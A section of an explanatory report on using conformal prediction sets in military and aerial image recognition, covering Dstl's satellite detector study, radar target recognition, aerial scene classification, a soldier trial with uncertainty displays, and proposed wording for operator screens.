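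A designer could keep some of the benefit of a strict system by adding a "none of these" button that sends the image to a second person. Using the button takes more effort than picking a label, which should discourage careless use. Button presses would also give engineers a sign that sets are missing true labels, which they can't get from the answers in a strict system. The system could also let an operator report an ambulance whether or not the set listed it, but require a colleague's agreement to report a tank that the set didn't list. Neither the strict nor the lenient version in the human study worked this way, so a designer would have to test how often operators used the button and how often they were right.

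## Tests on military and aerial imagery

The experiments with people used household objects, short texts, everyday photographs and medical recordings. Researchers have also tested conformal methods on satellite, drone and radar images, but those tests measured the software's output, not the decisions people made with it.

### A detector for satellite and drone images

Copley, Finlay and Hiett, of the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, carried out the study closest to an operator's work. *The Uncertain Object* (2024) applies conformal methods to object detectors for intelligence and surveillance. In their talk on the work, *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images* (2024), they gave their motivation as Tyche, a 150-kilogram satellite that UK Space Command launched in August 2024. Tyche processes images in orbit and has limited bandwidth, so it needs a small detector that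 can pick out what is worth sending to analysts.

The researchers used a compact version of YOLO, a widely used detector that draws boxes around objects. They trained one model on pictures from the Vision-1 satellite and another on a public collection of drone pictures of floating objects. The satellite pictures have a resolution of 3.5 metres, so a seven-metre truck would be about two pixels long. That is too small to tell a tank from a truck, so this is more a test of finding objects than of identifying vehicles.

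YOLO proposes thousands of boxes per image. Each box has an object score, which estimates whether it contains anything of interest, and a confidence score, which is the object score multiplied by the highest class probability. A box with an object score of 0.6 and a highest class probability of 0.5 has a confidence score of 0.3. The detector then discards boxes below a cutoff, which engineers often leave at its default value.

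Copley and colleagues chose the cutoff with conformal risk control, which can limit the average share of objects missed. They tested limits of 50%, 40% and 30% for the satellite model, and 30%, 20% and 10% for the drone model. Both models gave some real objects scores close to zero, and a cutoff low enough to keep those objects would also let through many false boxes. The researchers note that a missed object is generally the most serious error in intelligence work, but that too many false alarms frustrate analysts. So they also recorded a "detection multiple", apparently the number of boxes shown relative to the number of real objects.

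They conclude that conformal methods can find YOLO settings that guarantee low error rates. "Low" describes the 10% limit for drone pictures better than the 30% limit for satellite pictures, which would still let the detector miss three objects in ten.

### Objects that never get a set

Unlike a classifier, which only has to name what is in a picture, a detector has to find the object first. If the detector draws no box around an ambulance, there is nothing to attach a prediction set to, and the operator sees what looks like empty ground.

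Copley and colleagues assume that YOLO's initial boxes include every object of interest. If the boxes missed a quarter of the objects, no cutoff could bring the share missed below 25%. A similar limit probably affected Liu and Mohanty's driving tests.

A guarantee for labels applies only to the objects the detector finds. If it finds 70% of the vehicles and the prediction sets contain the true label for 90% of those, an operator gets a box with a correct set for 0.70 × 0.90, or 63%, of all vehicles. Engineers also have to calibrate the sets with the detector's final cutoff in place. If they lower the cutoff later, fainter objects will get boxes, and the prediction sets' old threshold may not give 90% coverage for them.

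The meaning of a guarantee also depends on whether it is measured per object or per image. Both of the following examples involve missing 10% of all vehicles.

| Example | Share of all vehicles missed | Average share missed per image | Images with at least one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image with a single vehicle, missed, and one with nine vehicles, all found | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten images with ten vehicles each, and one missed in each | 10% | 10% | 100% |

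When each calibration case is an image, conformal risk control with this loss limits the average share missed per image. In the second example no image is complete, although an operator who reads "10% missed" might reasonably think that nine images out of ten are.

Engineers could instead count each object as a separate case, but they would have to assume the objects are exchangeable. Ten trucks in one picture share haze and camera angle, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the others. A hundred pictures of ten trucks each therefore provide less information than a thousand separate pictures would.

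### Guarantees for the boxes

The second guarantee in the Dstl study concerns the chance that a predicted box contains the whole object. This matters because a box can cut off part of an object that an analyst needs to see in full.

One way to set a margin for predicted boxes is to measure, for each calibration object, how far the true box extends beyond the predicted one on its worst side. With 99 objects and an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the 80th smallest of these distances. If that is one pixel, the system extends every new box by one pixel on each side. Engineers use the worst side because if they calibrated each side separately at 90%, all four could be right together as little as 60% of the time.

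Copley and colleagues tried an error rate of 20% on the satellite model. Many boxes hardly changed size, but they could grow considerably when the detector placed them poorly. Lower error rates generally led to larger boxes. The researchers measured the increase in area and the loss of intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

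The same margin affects small objects far more than large ones. Adding one pixel on each side turns a box of 30 by 10 pixels into one of 32 by 12, which is 28% larger. If the original box was exact, intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.78. An exact box of 2 by 1 pixels around a truck would grow to 4 by 3, six times the original area, and intersection over union would fall to 0.17.

This guarantee covers only objects that the detector has drawn a box around. If the detector missed 30% of objects, and 20% of the boxes around the rest cut off part of the object, it would find and fully enclose 56% of all objects.

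Research on detection has developed quickly in civilian transport, where regulators want proof of safety. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied both methods to railway signals. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) studies images from aircraft coming in to land. A landing system that crops the image to the runway's box before looking for the runway's corners will fail to find them if the box cuts them off.

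Andéol and Masséna (2025), in *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*, observe that conformal work on object detection often covers only the position of the bounding box, and sometimes only the label. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives each detected object both an interval for its box and a set of labels. One version widens the interval when the model estimates a larger error, so a clear object can get a narrower margin than a blurred one. An operator would still need a separate figure for the objects the system failed to detect.

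### Radar targets of known and unknown types

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes collected by a moving antenna, so it works at night and through cloud. The images do not look much like photographs, and an army rarely has many images of an opponent's newest vehicle. Zelnio and Pavy (2019), in *Open set SAR target classification*, describe the resulting classification task as identifying target types that were in the training data and rejecting all others as unknown.

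Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024), in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, applied prediction sets to automatic target recognition (ATR) in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) imagery, both with and without unknown targets. They used only a small amount of measured radar data for training and calibration. They first corrected the classifier's confidence scores, then built the sets from the corrected scores.

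According to the abstract, the user chooses the rate at which the sets miss the true target. That rate alone does not show whether the sets are short enough to help an operator. For an unknown target, the set needs an entry such as "unknown", like the "joker" that Xie and colleagues proposed.

A small calibration sample makes it harder to handle both known target types and unknown ones. If engineers set aside 30 measured images and ten of them show targets to treat as unknown, 20 remain for the known types. The targets in those ten images may also have little in common with the next new vehicle.

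Some later work uses scores instead of sets. *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) produces an "identifiability" score to help people judge whether to accept a classification. The method outperformed others on two common datasets, but its score doesn't list the other possible classes.

### Aerial scenes with few labelled images

The most detailed figures come from *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction*, by Farhad Pourkamali-Anaraki. He took single frames from aerial videos on YouTube and divided them into seven categories: fire, flood, landslide, earthquake damage, traffic collision, construction and ploughing. He used 386 images for training, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing, and repeated the experiment 50 times with different random splits.

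Because 386 images are too few to train a large network from scratch, he used networks already trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the last layer of each. The table shows the average results for MobileNet, the smallest of the three networks. APS and RAPS are the scores based on running totals of softmax values.

| Nonconformity score | Coverage, 80% target | Set size | Coverage, 90% target | Set size |
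|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus softmax | 81% | 1.14 | 91% | 1.75 |
| APS | 92% | 1.86 | 95% | 2.48 |
| RAPS | 92% | 1.91 | 95% | 2.59 |

Random sets would need to contain 6.3 of the seven labels on average to reach 90% coverage, so sets of fewer than two labels narrow the options a great deal. ResNet-152, which has 17 times as many parameters as the smaller network, did only slightly better, with an average of 1.62 labels and 89% coverage. The small difference matters for a drone or satellite with too little computing power to run the larger network.

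Pourkamali-Anaraki recommends APS and RAPS for high-stakes uses because their coverage stayed above the target more consistently. With the one-minus-softmax score and a 90% target, coverage fell to 83% in the worst of the 50 trials. But with so few calibration and test images, chance alone would produce a spread of about 3 percentage points, which is what he observed. The lowest of 50 results would then be close to 83%.

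The extra coverage from APS and RAPS also comes with larger sets. Engineers who want a margin of safety can instead choose a lower error rate with the simpler score, one minus softmax. With a 90% target, that score reached 91% coverage with an average of 1.75 labels per set, while APS with an 80% target reached 92% with 1.86. By the formula for the sets, average coverage with 261 calibration images should exceed the target by less than half a percentage point unless scores tie. The overshoot therefore probably comes from the software, which may include the label that takes the running total past the threshold.

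Temperature scaling, the usual correction for confidence scores, did not reliably shorten the sets. With a 90% target, it cut the average APS set from 2.48 labels to 2.30 for MobileNet but lengthened it from 2.29 to 2.50 for ResNet. The correction sharpened MobileNet's scores because they had been underconfident and flattened ResNet's because they had been overconfident.

Some individual sets were easy to interpret. A clear picture of a fire produced the set {fire}, and a collision in bright, flame-like light produced {fire, traffic collision}. An operator could act sensibly on either. However, every split drew its calibration and test images from the same collection, so these results don't show how the method would perform in a new region or season.

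### The US Army's work on uncertainty

The US Army has also funded research on uncertainty in target recognition. C4ISRNET's *Army researchers seek to provide more data to soldiers through two projects* describes a tool that would give commanders confidence ratings from neural networks. Maggie Wigness, an Army researcher, told the outlet that people could make better-informed decisions if they knew how certain the system was.

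The account matches an August 2021 press release from the Army Research Laboratory, *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making*, which mentions aided target recognition as one application. The release cites the underlying paper, *On uncertainty and robustness in large-scale intelligent data fusion systems* (Marlin, Abdelzaher and colleagues, 2020), which offers a framework for identifying, representing and reducing uncertainty in systems that combine data from many sensors.

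Neither the release nor the paper's abstract mentions conformal prediction. A related Army project, described in *Robust Decision-Making in the Internet of Battlefield Things Using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cobb, Jalaian and colleagues, 2021), used a different technique. It classified vehicles by sound with networks that replace each fixed internal weight with a range of plausible values. Disagreement between the resulting predictions indicates uncertainty but carries no coverage guarantee. Engineers could add that guarantee by using such a network's output as the score in a conformal system. The research is therefore evidence that the Army wants uncertainty estimates, but not that it has experience with prediction sets.

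The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises a workshop at which one speaker, Dr. Roth, discussed conformal prediction. He gave the example of a blurry picture of a small rodent. The viewer may not know whether it is a squirrel, a weasel or a muskrat, but can be confident that it isn't a truck. He pointed out that the length of a set shows how uncertain the model is and the contents show what it is uncertain about.

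### Recent work and a trial with soldiers

Defence and drone research from 2025 and 2026 has expressed uncertainty in several ways. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines* (2025) used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. It also describes existing networks for mine clearance as vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

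*Learning to Navigate Under Imperfect Perception* (2025) uses conformal methods to limit the share of hazards missing from maps based on satellite images. On two benchmarks, its maps included up to six times as many of the hazards as those from comparison methods. The maps go to route-planning software, so no operator sees a prediction set.

Larger trials of target recognition are under way. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* describes an exercise involving about 200 Dstl scientists. One aim is to help pilots by combining information from several airborne sensors. Such an exercise could compare displays of prediction sets with displays of single confidence scores, because the organisers know what each target is.

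As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have given conformal prediction sets to military operators. The closest is a virtual-reality experiment that showed US soldiers an uncertain estimate in another form. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29 for *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*.

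Each soldier watched a figure walk towards them and decided from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. In one condition, a plain box surrounded the figure. In the other two, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed a simulated AI's estimate of the threat. An estimate of 75% filled three quarters of the bar or eight of the dots. The estimate changed continually and became more accurate as the figure approached.

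The researchers expected these displays to improve accuracy, and the dots to improve it most, but found little evidence that any display changed the overall error rate. Soldiers made errors on about 40% of the figures that started farther away and 30% of those that started nearer.

The displays did seem to change the kind of error. When the camouflage was unmixed, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy" with only the box. For figures that started far away, 18% of those answers were wrong, compared with 33% with the dots. The error rate for "friendly" answers hardly changed. The intervals around the 18% and 33% overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

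Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the AI when a target is hard to see. This is worrying because the simulated estimate was least accurate at long range. The figures mistaken for enemies were friendly soldiers, so an uncertain display could weaken a habit that prevents friendly fire.

Soldiers took an average of 3.3 seconds to decide, while people in the large ImageNet trial took more than a minute per photograph and still gained little from long sets. A soldier under time pressure could probably use a set of at most two or three labels.

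### What a display would have to state

None of these studies specifies what an operator's screen should show about a prediction set, though Copley and colleagues want analysts to receive a level of confidence with the output. They also plan to monitor satellite data for changes that should prompt retraining. Pourkamali-Anaraki suggests that experts look more closely at images whose sets contain more than one label, while Singh and colleagues send empty sets to a human reviewer. Bhattacharjee and Jung recommend watching for a rise in average set size.

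*From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, notes that trust in a system currently rests largely on whether it has proved accurate under its expected conditions of use. An operator can apply that standard only after learning those conditions from the screen or a briefing. *JSP 936 V1.1*, the UK MoD's policy on dependable military AI, covers software for detecting and identifying objects, so UK developers will need to document those conditions anyway.

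The wording in the next table is an inference from the evidence on guarantees and human decisions, and nobody has tested it. It is written for a hypothetical six-label vehicle system with a 90% coverage target and a detector that misses 30% of objects.

| What the operator needs to know | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Target rate | "Across all test pictures, 9 lists in 10 contained the right label. This list may be more or less reliable." |
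| Conditions of calibration | "Calibrated in June on 1,000 clear daylight pictures from this camera. Not calibrated for snow." |
| Meaning of an empty set | "No label passed the threshold. The vehicle may still be one of the six." |
| Meaning of a full set | "The system could not rule out any of its six labels. The object may also be something else." |
| Current coverage | "Experts checked 100 pictures last week, and 91 lists contained the right label." |
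| Undetected objects | "The detector misses about 3 objects in 10. Unmarked ground may not be empty." |

The first line is meant to keep readers from taking an average rate as the probability for one picture, a misreading that the trials by Babbar and Cresswell encouraged. The risk may be greater among British intelligence analysts, who use a standard scale of probability words on which 90% is "highly likely". An analyst who saw "90%" beside {tank, carrier} might wrongly report that the vehicle was highly likely to be one of the two. If coverage of ambulances is much lower than the average, the display should give that figure separately.

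Reporting current coverage requires recent images with verified labels. A monitor that only detects changes in the images can't measure coverage. If nobody has checked coverage since June, for example, the display should say so instead of repeating the 90% target. A system that adjusts its threshold during use must also notify the operator when it does.

Six lines of text are too much for someone who has three seconds to decide. A designer could cover the fixed information in operator training and show a warning only when conditions fall outside the calibration data. Operators might then take the absence of a warning as a sign that coverage has held, so the system would also need to show when it can't determine this.
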